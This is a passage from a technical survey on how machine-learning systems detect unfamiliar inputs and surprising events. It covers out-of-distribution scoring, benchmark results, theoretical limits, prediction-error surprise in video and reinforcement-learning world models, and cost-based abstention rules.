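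*Reconstruction error* comes from giving the network a second job at which it should fail on novel inputs. In the early 1990s, the network in a self-driving van called NavLab predicted the steering angle from a camera image and also tried to reproduce the image. The score is the difference between the image and the copy:

A(*x*) = the size of (*x* − reconstructed *x*)

If the copy was poor, the steering angle was probably unreliable too. The method is difficult because the network's capacity has to be limited. With too much capacity, the network learns to compress images in general, so it also makes good copies of images unlike any in its training data. Dietterich said in his 2024 talk that very few people can get the method to work with deep networks.

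### How researchers grade detectors

A detector's error rates change with its threshold, so researchers usually compare scores with a number that doesn't depend on one. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random novel input looks more novel to the detector than a random familiar one. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, write it in a form that counts ties as half:

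AUROC = P(S(familiar) > S(novel)) + ½ × P(S(familiar) = S(novel))

Suppose three familiar photographs have maximum logits of 12, 9 and 5, and two novel ones have 7 and 4. The familiar photograph scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one familiar and one novel photograph, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

The second common number is *FPR@95*, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. A "positive" here is an image that the detector accepts as familiar, so FPR@95 is the share of novel images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, and lower is better.

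Dietterich's talk includes a 2020 comparison on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network learned 80 of the classes, and the other 20 were treated as novel. Maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.72 and maximum softmax 0.67. The distance methods did no better than guessing. The local outlier factor scored 0.44, and isolation forest, which measures how few random cuts it takes to separate a point from the rest, scored 0.51. Both are long-established methods that work well on ordinary tables of measurements, so their failure on learned features needed an explanation.

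### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer proposed that the maximum logit responds to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. During training, a network learns features that help distinguish its labels, and an object of another kind activates fewer of them. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, a familiar image activated about ten features above a strength of 1, and a novel image activated about six.

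This would also explain why isolation forest performed poorly. Training had moved the images of each familiar class away from the centre of the feature space into a separate cluster. Novel images activated few features. Most stayed near the centre, and others fell inside a familiar cluster. Isolation forest searches for points at the edge of the data, so it would tend to miss both groups.

Dietterich and Guyer tested the hypothesis by blurring objects. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven others, such as cats and buses, as novel. They then copied the familiar test pictures and heavily blurred the object in each copy, leaving the background sharp. Any feature whose strength changed must have depended at least partly on the object. This let them sort the features by whether each one weakened or strengthened when the object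 became unrecognisable, and by whether it counted for or against the label.

Next they worked out which features had lowered the maximum logit in 857 pictures of novel objects. The lowest maximum logit was about 7.5 below the average for familiar pictures of the same label. The absence of features that normally respond to an object and count in favour of the label accounted for 6.2 of this difference. Features that respond to an object and count against the label, which should have fired if the network had been detecting something strange about the object, accounted for 0.13. Across all 857 pictures, the missing favourable features explained almost all the variation in the maximum logit.

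The experiment supports the hypothesis well for this network, though the detector it explains was weak, with an AUROC of 0.67. Dietterich later reported similar results for vision transformers, a newer type of network.

If the hypothesis is right, a detector will tend to miss a novelty when the image also contains strong familiar features. Dietterich's example is an elephant with wings. The trunk, ears and legs activate the elephant features, so the elephant logit stays high and the classifier ignores the wings. An ordinary picture of a dog and an unknown animal should go undetected for the same reason. One remedy is to find the objects first and score each one separately. In a wildlife-style version of this approach, *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) computes maximum logits for the species and activity in each box of an image, then combines their averages with an estimate of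 how common such an image is.

The hypothesis also predicts false alarms when something hides part of a familiar object. When Dietterich and Guyer compared blurred familiar objects with sharp novel ones, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A more useful prediction is that a network with more features should detect novelty better. The researchers trained one network on 10 classes from CIFAR-100 and another on the same 10 plus 80 more, then tested both on the remaining 10. The extra training raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. For both networks, the novelty score used only the logits of the original 10 classes, so the gain must have come from better features.

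### Near and far: results in 2026

Modern benchmarks separate *near-OOD* images, which resemble the familiar classes in meaning or appearance, from *far-OOD* images, which differ more, and the gap between the two groups is large. OpenOOD, the standard test suite, sorts its data sets this way, as Genç et al. (2026) describe in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*.

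Some of the best far-OOD results come from models such as CLIP, which learned to match images with text. Developers can give such a model the names of the familiar classes and also a long list of other words, called negative labels. The score is the share of the image's total similarity that falls on the familiar names:

S(*x*) = similarity to familiar names / (similarity to familiar names + similarity to negative labels)

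This differs from the earlier scores because an image can now count as novel by resembling something else. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) proposes a way to choose the words. The table gives its results on one near and one far data set for each familiar collection. ImageNet-1K is a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Familiar images | Near OOD: AUROC / FPR@95 | Far OOD: AUROC / FPR@95 |
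|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | NINCO: 0.84 / 60.9% | Textures: 0.97 / 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10: 0.84 / 60.1% | MNIST: 0.9997 / 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100: 0.92 / 37.3% | MNIST: 1.00 / 0.00% |

MNIST consists of handwritten digits, so the perfect scores only show that the detector can tell digits from photographs of animals and vehicles. On near-OOD images, the same detector fails to flag more than half of the novel pictures in two of the three tests. CLIP has also probably seen most of these "novel" things in its own training. They count as novel because they are not on the list of familiar names.

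Older networks do worse even on far-OOD images. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports averages over three far-OOD sets for ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier. Maximum softmax reached an AUROC of 0.85 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.74. The *energy score*, the logarithm of the sum in the softmax denominator, reached 0.89 but still missed 38% of the novel images.

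Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built the hardest near-OOD test so far from mistakes in ImageNet. They started with 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators compared each image with the most similar classes, using image searches and a language model's description. They kept 655 images that showed a clearly identifiable object outside those 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

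Rozumnyi and colleagues then tried 21 detectors on each of eight ImageNet classifiers, as well as several detectors built on CLIP-style models. At the usual threshold, every combination missed at least 51% of the novel images. The lowest miss rate for each ImageNet classifier ranged from 64.4%, with the large recent network DINOv3-7B, to 80.2%. For EVA02-L, another strong network, the lowest rate was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, which implies a rate of between 17% and 21% on NINCO, far below that of the CLIP-based method in the table.

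For most uses, 64% would be too pessimistic a forecast, because the test used only images that the people who built ImageNet had failed to screen out. But the figure does apply to the objects that distort an insect count most, because they look like a particular stonefly. The more a new category resembles a known one, the more confidently the classifier confuses them, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

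The new results also count against one prediction of the familiarity hypothesis. Dietterich and Guyer expected maximum logit to beat the Mahalanobis distance because it considers only the features relevant to each label. It did so in all five of their comparisons, scoring 0.88 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, for example. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests, however, versions of the Mahalanobis distance were best for six of the eight classifiers, though their lead over the next-best detector was small, at 2.1 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 2.8 for DINOv3-7B. These versions first rescale every image's feature vector to the same length, which removes the information that novel images have weaker features overall. Most of the newer networks had also trained on far more varied pictures, so they may have features for many novel objects that the 2022 networks could not represent.

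Detectors can work less well on a more accurate classifier, although researchers have often assumed that accuracy helps. Krumpl and colleagues applied 21 detectors to 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained. Detection improved as accuracy rose to 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50, and then declined slightly as accuracy rose further. Some training methods that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of images, also narrow the range of maximum logits, which makes familiar and novel images harder to separate. No detector was best for all 56 versions.

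### Do the scores measure the right thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better formulas cannot fix these errors. A detector is supposed to determine whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. But a classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its own labels apart, and these may not distinguish inputs that belong to those labels from inputs that don't.

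A distance score measures how far an input's features are from those of the training images, so it can miss an input that lies outside the training data but has similar features. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on images of dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so it produced nearly the same features for both. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

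Even when the network has the right features, developers can't know which ones the detector should use before a novelty appears. Choosing the most informative directions in feature space with the help of the novel images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of novel images made detection worse on others.

Softmax and logit scores measure a third property, whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. Familiar images can make it unsure, since many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues used the scores to separate such photographs from novel images, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The classifier can also be confident about novel images. Pictures of striped textures, for example, got the same confidence scores as familiar images. Across 14 networks and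 several novel data sets, FPR@95 for scores of this kind averaged more than 60%.

Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images to show that some of the error cannot be removed. No real detector could do this, because it would need the novel images in advance. Even this "oracle" made mistakes on the harder data sets, and the researchers treat its error as the minimum for any method that uses the same features. For the largest network they tried, which had trained on internet-scale data, that minimum was still over 5% (measured as one minus the oracle's AUROC).

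One usual remedy is to average many networks, which measures how much they disagree about the label. With enough training data the networks stop disagreeing, even though novel objects still exist. Another remedy is to add a label for "anything else" and train the network on examples of other things. The researchers tried this on a network that knew keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples. The network then recognised bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

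Training a network to be unsure about a set of outliers improved detection on most benchmarks, but it reduced accuracy by over 10% under covariate shift, where known classes appear in unfamiliar forms. If the input is a dog in a raincoat, for example, it is better for the network to output "dog" than to raise an alarm.

It might seem better to model the familiar data directly and flag whatever is improbable. Li and colleagues reply with an example in one dimension. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, novel values follow one centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data treats −2 and 2 as equally improbable, although 2 is much more likely to be novel. Its AUROC works out at about 0.86. An absurd model that places the familiar data far off to the left does better, at about 0.92, because it ranks the values from left to right. The reason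 is that

P(novel | *x*) / P(familiar | *x*) = [P(*x* | novel) / P(*x* | familiar)] × [P(novel) / P(familiar)]

and a model of the familiar data supplies only P(*x* | familiar). The missing term, P(*x* | novel), is the same one that made the catch-all hypothesis so arbitrary in the coin example.

The best reply to this criticism accepts most of it but holds that the methods are still useful. A smoke alarm detects particles in the air rather than fire itself, but it is worth installing because the two often occur together. These detection methods are also indirect, but on far-OOD images their results are often right. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, write that detection "works reasonably well in practice". The network that confused cats with dogs had only three labels, and Dietterich and Guyer's experiment with 80 extra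 classes shows how much broader training can help. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection.

A defender of using uncertainty to detect novelty could also argue that confusing the two does little harm when both call for the same response. An ecologist doesn't much care which distribution a specimen came from, only whether its label is wrong. If the classifier is uncertain about a familiar stonefly, it is sensible to send the specimen to an expert, even though a benchmark would count that as a false alarm.

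This defence works when the classifier is hesitant, but not when it is confidently wrong, as with the striped textures. Fi-ImageNet suggests that such errors are still common on near-OOD images, even with 2026 networks. Li and colleagues are therefore right about novel objects that resemble familiar ones, but their description of the whole approach as "fundamentally flawed" is too strong for easier cases.

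### What theory rules out

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no method for detecting out-of-distribution inputs can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which novel distributions matter. Intuitively, if novel inputs could be anything at all, they might all lie outside whatever region a detector treats as suspicious.

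Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), examined whether a learner that collects more and more familiar data will approach the best detector available to it. They define the error to minimise as

risk = (1 − α) × error on familiar inputs + α × error on novel inputs

where α is the share of novel inputs, which the learner doesn't know. They proved that learning is possible only if, for every α, the lowest achievable risk equals (1 − α) times the lowest achievable familiar error plus α times the lowest achievable novel error. In other words, minimising one error must not get in the way of minimising the other.

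A detector cannot avoid all errors when familiar and novel inputs overlap. Some caddisfly larvae build cases from bits of twig and leaf, so a photograph of a case could look just like a photograph of debris. A detector trained on caddisflies will wrongly accept debris if it accepts all such photographs, and will miss caddisflies if it rejects them. The best compromise depends on how much of this debris the samples contain, which cannot be learned from caddisfly photographs alone.

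Fang and colleagues also proved that learning to detect novel inputs can be impossible even when familiar and novel inputs do not overlap. A finite set of training images leaves gaps, and an unseen image in one of them could be either familiar or novel, because the same training data could have arisen in both cases. The proof covers detectors of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many different inputs as familiar. Their 2024 paper extends the impossibility results to AUROC.

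Some results are positive. Detection is learnable for images when the novel ones differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style (the far-OOD case). Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard called non-uniform learnability. The theorems rule out general guarantees, but a particular detector may still do well on the novel inputs it meets.

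### How many alarms are real

A detector with excellent scores can still produce mostly false alarms if novel inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel inputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. Among 100,000 inputs:

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 1.9%, are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.095% while the detection rate stayed at 95%.

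The 95% catch rate is also optimistic for near-OOD images. The CLIP-based method missed 60.9% of NINCO images at the same false alarm rate, so it would catch about 39 of the 100 novel inputs. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would then be real.

AUROC and FPR@95 do not show this problem because neither depends on how common novel inputs are. The 655 images in Fi-ImageNet make up about 1.3% of ImageNet's validation set, which gives a rough idea of how common novel inputs are in a collection that people had already checked. But if half of the objects in a kicknet sample are novel, the detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones is right in 95% of its alarms.

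Whether a low share of real alarms matters depends on the consequences of each alarm. An expert who would be identifying insects anyway might accept fifty false alarms for every real one, but that ratio would be unacceptable in a car that brakes at every alarm.

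## Measuring surprise in models that predict what happens next

A detector that scores one image at a time can't catch an event in which every image looks ordinary. If a ball rolls behind a box and never comes out, each frame of the video shows a familiar object or an empty floor, and only the sequence is wrong. To detect this, a system needs a model that predicts what comes next. At each step, the model predicts the next observation, and the system measures the gap between that prediction and what the sensors record. Researchers call the size of this gap *surprise*.

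### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

If the model gives each possible observation a probability, the usual measure is *surprisal*:

surprisal = −log<sub>2</sub> P(observation)

Surprisal is measured in bits. An event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

High surprisal is evidence against a model only when it exceeds the amount expected under that model. Any particular run of 20 flips of a fair coin has a probability of 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million, so its surprisal is 20 bits. Every other run of 20 flips has the same surprisal, so 20 bits is exactly the expected amount. Now suppose a model gives heads a probability of 90%. The expected surprisal for 20 flips is about 9.4 bits, because most of them should be unsurprising heads. If the coin then gives 10 heads and 10 tails, the surprisal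 is 34.7 bits, and the extra 25 bits are strong evidence that the 90% figure is wrong.

Many video models output a single prediction instead of probabilities, and researchers use the distance between the prediction and the observation as the surprise. This is surprisal in disguise if one assumes that prediction errors follow a bell curve with the same spread, σ, everywhere. With natural logarithms,

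surprisal = distance² / (2σ²) + a constant

The assumption is often false. It treats leaves in the wind as though they were as predictable as a parked car.

*Bayesian surprise* measures how far an observation moves the model's beliefs, using the KL divergence introduced earlier:

Bayesian surprise = D(beliefs after the observation ‖ beliefs before it)

The two measures can differ greatly. A program that is certain a coin is fair gets 20 bits of surprisal from 20 flips but no Bayesian surprise, because no flip can change its beliefs. Bayesian surprise also fades once a program's beliefs settle, even if they settle on something false. For the earlier program, which considered only 0.4 and 0.6 as probabilities of heads, 18 heads in 20 flips move its beliefs by 0.98 bits, out of a possible 1. A second run with the same counts moves them by only about 0.002 bits, although both hypotheses are still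 false.

### Tests borrowed from infant research

Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists show them two similar scenes, one of them physically impossible, and measure which one the infants look at longer. Researchers can easily adapt this *violation-of-expectation* test to predictive models by measuring prediction error instead of looking time. They match the two videos in everything except the impossible event, so a difference in surprise should come from that event. A model that guesses which video is impossible is right about half the time.

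Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) gave this test to V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture. One network, the encoder, turns video into a *representation*, a compact list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, receives a video with parts missing and predicts the representation of those parts. Because the model never has to reproduce pixels, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details. The researchers gave the trained model the first frames of a video, had it predict the representation of the next frames, and measured the distance between that prediction and the representation of the actual frames.

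V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. On two other sets, it scored 66% (GRASP) and 62% (InfLevel-lab). VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two language models that accept video (Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro). The language models don't output a prediction error, so the researchers asked them which video was impossible. Even a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of video beat chance on IntPhys.

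These figures are somewhat inflated, because Garrido and colleagues chose the number of past frames that gave each model its best result on each property. Scores also varied widely between kinds of event. On GRASP, a smaller version of V-JEPA scored 98% on whether objects have support, compared with 58% for untrained networks, but it did not significantly outperform them on colour changes, objects passing through each other or collisions. The researchers suspect that the model receives too few frames per second to follow precise contacts.

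### IntPhys 2

The near-perfect score on IntPhys did not carry over to harder videos. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,416 videos with realistic lighting, textures and backgrounds, and in many of them the camera moves. Objects also stay hidden for longer than in the older tests, so the model has to retain more. The videos come in groups of four. In one group, a silver ball rolls down a path. When a brick blocks the path, the ball bounces off it in the possible video and passes through it in the impossible one. When the path is clear, the ball rolls straight on in the possible video and swerves in the impossible one. Each movement is therefore possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model cannot succeed just because one kind of movement is harder to predict.

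The table gives accuracy on both tests. The held-out videos are a separate set whose answers are unpublished. Random guessing would score 50%.

| | Older IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
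| GPT-4o | not given | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| People | not given | 96.4% | 92.4% |

Each main-set score is again the model's best, usually from about a dozen runs with different settings. The researchers ran each model only once on the held-out set. V-JEPA 2's score there equals 97 of 172 pairs correct, and random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best systems of late 2026 would achieve.

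More video doesn't seem to be enough to close the gap. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three small children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. In the same comparison, V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%, and a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54%. These scores are all so close to chance that their order means little. Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics partly by moving and seeing what changes, which a model can't do with recorded video.

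They also plotted surprise frame by frame for two pairs of videos. The curves for the possible and impossible videos had nearly the same shape, even in the pair that every model got right. The answer depended on a small difference between two averages, which they call "highly sensitive to noise".

### Whether surprise occurs where the violation does

A model can pass a violation-of-expectation test for the wrong reason. If its average error is higher for the impossible video because of something in the background, the test still counts the answer as correct. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked for this by marking the frames and the parts of the picture where each violation becomes visible. They then calculated

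score = error on the impossible video − error on the possible video

once over everything the model predicted and once over the marked parts only. A positive score counts as correct.

They tried this on 150 pairs from the Physical Concepts collection, using a small V-JEPA model early in its training on children's head-camera videos. Both scores were correct for 47 pairs and both were wrong for 60. In 24 pairs only the local score was correct, because averaging over the whole picture had hidden a real signal. In the other 19 only the overall score was correct. In one of these, the model had a higher error on the possible video where the violation occurred, and unrelated errors elsewhere pushed the total just above zero.

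So the two scores disagreed on 28.7% of pairs at one stage of training. By the end of training, they agreed on about 89% of pairs, but accuracy on this collection was still close to 50%, so they often agreed on the wrong answer. Larger models show the problem too, though not always in the same direction. On videos that test whether objects move continuously, the model that Su and colleagues trained on head-camera recordings dropped from about 80% to 54% when only the marked parts counted, while a much larger V-JEPA model rose from about 68% to 73%.

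Oddly, a possible event can produce more error than an impossible one at the site of the violation. Xu and Cai offer a tentative explanation, which they have not tested. In the possible video an object may be moving through the marked area, while in the impossible one it has vanished. A moving object is harder to predict in detail than an empty floor. If they are right, prediction error partly measures how busy a scene is, so a disappearance can reduce the error.

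This matters more outside the laboratory, because a robot never gets the matched possible video. It has one stream of observations and must decide whether the error is too high. Bordes and colleagues point out that errors are hard to compare across scenes because each scene has its own ordinary level of error. Suppose a quiet room normally gives an error of 1 and a busy street gives 1.5. If an object vanishes in the room and raises the error to 3 in two of 50 moments, the room's average is only 1.08, still well below the street's. The maximum, 3, is a much better signal. Garrido and colleagues found that the maximum worked better than the average when V-JEPA judged single videos. But one garbled frame can also produce a high maximum.

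### Teleports and changes of colour

A measure of surprise is more useful if it responds to changes that matter and ignores the rest. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in a small predictive model of the same name, which also takes the agent's actions into account. The tests used three simulated tasks: in TwoRoom, a dot moves between two rooms through a door; in PushT, an agent pushes a T-shaped block; and in Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. Partway through an episode, the researchers either moved an object to a random place or changed its colour.

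The teleport raised LeWorldModel's surprise significantly in all three tasks. The colour change caused a smaller increase that was not significant. Two rival models reacted significantly to both changes in TwoRoom and PushT, but neither gave a reliable signal in Cube.

In *Two Actions from One State*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retested LeWorldModel against their own variant, Fork-JEPA. They argue that a model learns too little about actions from ordinary recordings, because a recording shows only the one action that the agent took in each situation. If the agent always turns left at a certain corner, the model may predict every recorded outcome correctly without learning what a right turn would do. They therefore returned the simulator to a saved state, ran two different actions from it, and trained the model to predict the difference between the outcomes. Because both runs start from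 the same state, that difference isolates the effect of the action.

The test compared surprise at a teleport with surprise at a colour change, using 100 matched events per task. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model reacts equally to both.

| Task | Fork-JEPA | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| PushT | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Cube | 3.0 | 1.9 |

LeWorldModel's ratio of 1.3 on TwoRoom is a weaker result than its own paper suggests. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since one paper tested for statistical significance and the other compared sizes. Wu and colleagues interpret the ratios as a sign that learning what actions can do helps a model detect outcomes they can't produce. That is plausible, but Fork-JEPA also adds a training step in which the model reconstructs the previous state from the next one. The surprise test compares only the complete models, so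 it doesn't separate the effects of the two additions.

Whether a high ratio is desirable depends on which changes affect the system's task. Objects don't normally change colour by themselves, and Garrido and colleagues counted V-JEPA's poor results on colour changes as a gap in its understanding of physics. Insensitivity to colour is helpful in a robot that pushes blocks, since colour doesn't affect how they slide, but it would be dangerous in a car approaching a traffic light.

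### Changed rules in games and simulated robots

A teleport happens once, and then the old rules apply again. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, surprise fell after the jump as new observations entered the model's recent history. A permanent change is more serious because the model's predictions stay wrong until someone corrects the model. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) studied such changes in *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The main program in the study used DreamerV2, a learned world model that summarises the past, predicts its summary of the next screen, and corrects that summary when the screen arrives.

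Turning these summaries back into pictures makes the failure visible. During training, the pictures resemble the real screen. When lava appears in a simple maze game, or the cars in the Atari game Freeway become invisible, the pictures differ radically from the screen. The program keeps using the strategy it learned under the old rules, even though that strategy may now be useless or harmful.

To raise an alarm, most methods need a threshold for how much error is too much. Choosing a good one requires some idea of how large the unforeseen change will be, which is exactly what developers don't have. Zollicoffer and colleagues replace the fixed threshold with a second quantity that the model computes for itself. Call the model's estimate of the current situation, given both its history and the new screen, the *full estimate*. The situation counts as normal if

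D(full ‖ history only) ≤ D(full ‖ neither) − D(full ‖ screen only)

The left side is a form of Bayesian surprise. It measures how far the new screen moved the estimate from the prediction based on the history. The screen changes beliefs about the current state of the game, not its rules, because the model's weights no longer change. The right side measures how much better the screen alone does than a guess made with no screen and no history.

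Under the old rules, the model predicts the screen well from the history, so the left side is small. It can also make a good estimate from the screen alone, so the right side is large. If the left side is 2 and the right side is 30 − 5 = 25, the condition holds and there is no alarm. After a rule change, the model predicts the screen badly from the history and can't interpret the screen well either. The left side might rise to 40 and the right side fall to 30 − 20 = 10, which sets off the alarm. A negative right side always sets off the alarm, because the left side is a KL divergence and can't be below zero.

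The new method had a false alarm rate of at most 1% in the unchanged games and robot simulations. An earlier method, whose threshold the researchers had to tune for each environment, averaged 31% in the Atari games and 28% in the robot simulations. The new method's delay, which is the average number of steps between the first visible sign of a change and the alarm, varied a great deal, as these examples show. An AUROC of 0.5 again corresponds to guessing.

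| Change | Delay in steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | under 0.01 | 0.99 or more |
| Maze game: lava appears | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Seaquest: gravity changes | 45.8 | 0.95 |
| Boxing: one-armed variant | 52.6 | 0.71 |
| Four-legged robot: higher damping | 112.9 | 0.51 |

The result in the last row is no better than chance. Higher damping changes how the robot moves but not what anything looks like, and the model only receives images, so it may have had little to react to. In some of the robot simulations, the earlier method reacted much faster, but partly because it raised so many alarms. In the simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, its false alarm rate reached 68%.

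The method has the advantage of needing no threshold, but it still makes assumptions. The researchers chose the rule that compares the two sides, and they justify it by how DreamerV2 behaves during training. The method also worked with a transformer-based model, where the delays in Freeway grew to between 3 and 13 steps. It can't be applied to diffusion models that generate images directly, so for these they instead compared pictures, using a threshold.

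### Harmless surprises and vague predictions

The maze game also produced alarms unrelated to the change the researchers were testing. They had trained the program to walk from the left side of the maze to a goal on the right, so it had almost no experience of the far side of the door. In the test they disabled the goal, and the program wandered and looked back. The alarm then went off when the program saw the open door from the far side, although the door had been there all along. Only 49% of the method's judgements were correct, but this rose to 91% when the researchers trained the program from both sides of the maze.

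The alarm was correct in one sense, since the model had not encountered this view before, but it was useless to anyone who wanted to know about the goal. Programs that learn by trial and error are especially prone to this problem because they visit fewer places as they improve. More exploration during training is a sensible remedy where mistakes do little harm, as in a simulator.

Other harmless events are unpredictable however much a model has seen. IntPhys 2 includes a small set of videos that differ only in passing clouds or light wind, because such details can affect a model's score. V-JEPA's design helps because its encoder may discard the movement of the clouds. A model could also predict how uncertain it is, so that a large error on blowing leaves counts for less than a small one on a parked car.

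Both solutions make it easier for a model to keep surprise low without understanding anything. When an encoder discards too much, the surprise score doesn't reveal it. In the worst case, which Maes and colleagues call *collapse*, the encoder gives every image nearly the same representation. The predictor is then almost always right, and surprise stays near zero whatever happens. Maes and colleagues prevent this with an extra training term that forces the representations to spread out, but the term doesn't determine which details the encoder keeps. A model that predicts its own uncertainty can also keep surprise low, by making forecasts so broad that they are hardly ever wrong. Training penalises such vague forecasts on familiar data, where sharper predictions score better, but not in situations the training data never covered.

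A vague prediction can completely hide an error. Suppose a program treats a coin as fair, and the coin lands heads 18 times out of 20. The surprisal of that sequence is 20 bits, exactly the expected value. The error becomes detectable if the program predicts the number of heads instead of the sequence. The expected surprisal is then about 3.2 bits, but the actual surprisal is 12.4 bits.

Too little surprise can also be a warning. If a program gives heads a fixed probability of 0.6, the expected surprise over 20 flips is 19.4 bits, but 18 heads and two tails give only 15.9. An alarm triggered only by high surprise would not go off, even though the coin is behaving quite differently from the program's model.

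## What a system can do after noticing: abstain, fall back, replan or revise its model

Once a system has flagged an unfamiliar input or a failed prediction, it can decline to answer, hand control to something simpler, make a new plan or change its model. These responses, listed from least to most ambitious, all rely on some part of the system still representing the world correctly.

### Declining to answer

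*Abstention* usually means passing the case to a person. The oldest rule for when to abstain comes from work on machines that read characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the recognition system with the lowest expected cost. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give the modern form of the rule. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs *c*. If the top label has probability *p*, answering costs 1 − *p* on average, so the system should

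reject if *p* ≤ 1 − *c*

Suppose a wrong name in the ecologists' count is ten times as bad as using an expert's time on one insect. Then *c* is 0.1, and the classifier should answer only if its top probability is above 0.9. The twig that softmax scored at 94% passes this threshold, so the classifier calls it a stonefly. Going by that score, the expected loss from answering is 0.06, less than the 0.1 for asking the expert. The actual loss is 1, because every name on the list is wrong. A threshold of 0.95 would send this twig to the expert, but not one scored at 97%.

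Chow's rule gives the best possible decisions if the probabilities are correct, and Chow assumed that the style of the characters and the statistics of the noise were known. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues show in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) that the rule can make arbitrarily bad decisions when some inputs belong to a class missing from training. Suppose the true probabilities for a photograph are 89% twig, 10% stonefly and 1% caddisfly. A classifier that knows only the two insects divides 100% between them in the same ratio, so it gives the stonefly 10/11, or 91%. The photograph passes the threshold, despite the 89% chance that it shows a twig. If a classifier knows ten insects and all are equally likely, its top probability is 10% whether the chance of a twig is zero or 99%.

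Narasimhan and colleagues also derive the best rule for a mixture of familiar and novel inputs:

reject if (1 − *a* − *b*) × (1 − *p*) + *b* × P(*x* | novel) / P(*x* | familiar) > *a*

Here *a* is the loss from rejecting a familiar input and *b* the loss from accepting a novel one. If *b* is zero, this becomes a version of Chow's rule. With *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.94, the first term is 0.036. The rule rejects the photograph if the ratio is above about 0.21, meaning that the image is more than about a fifth as probable among novel things as among familiar ones.

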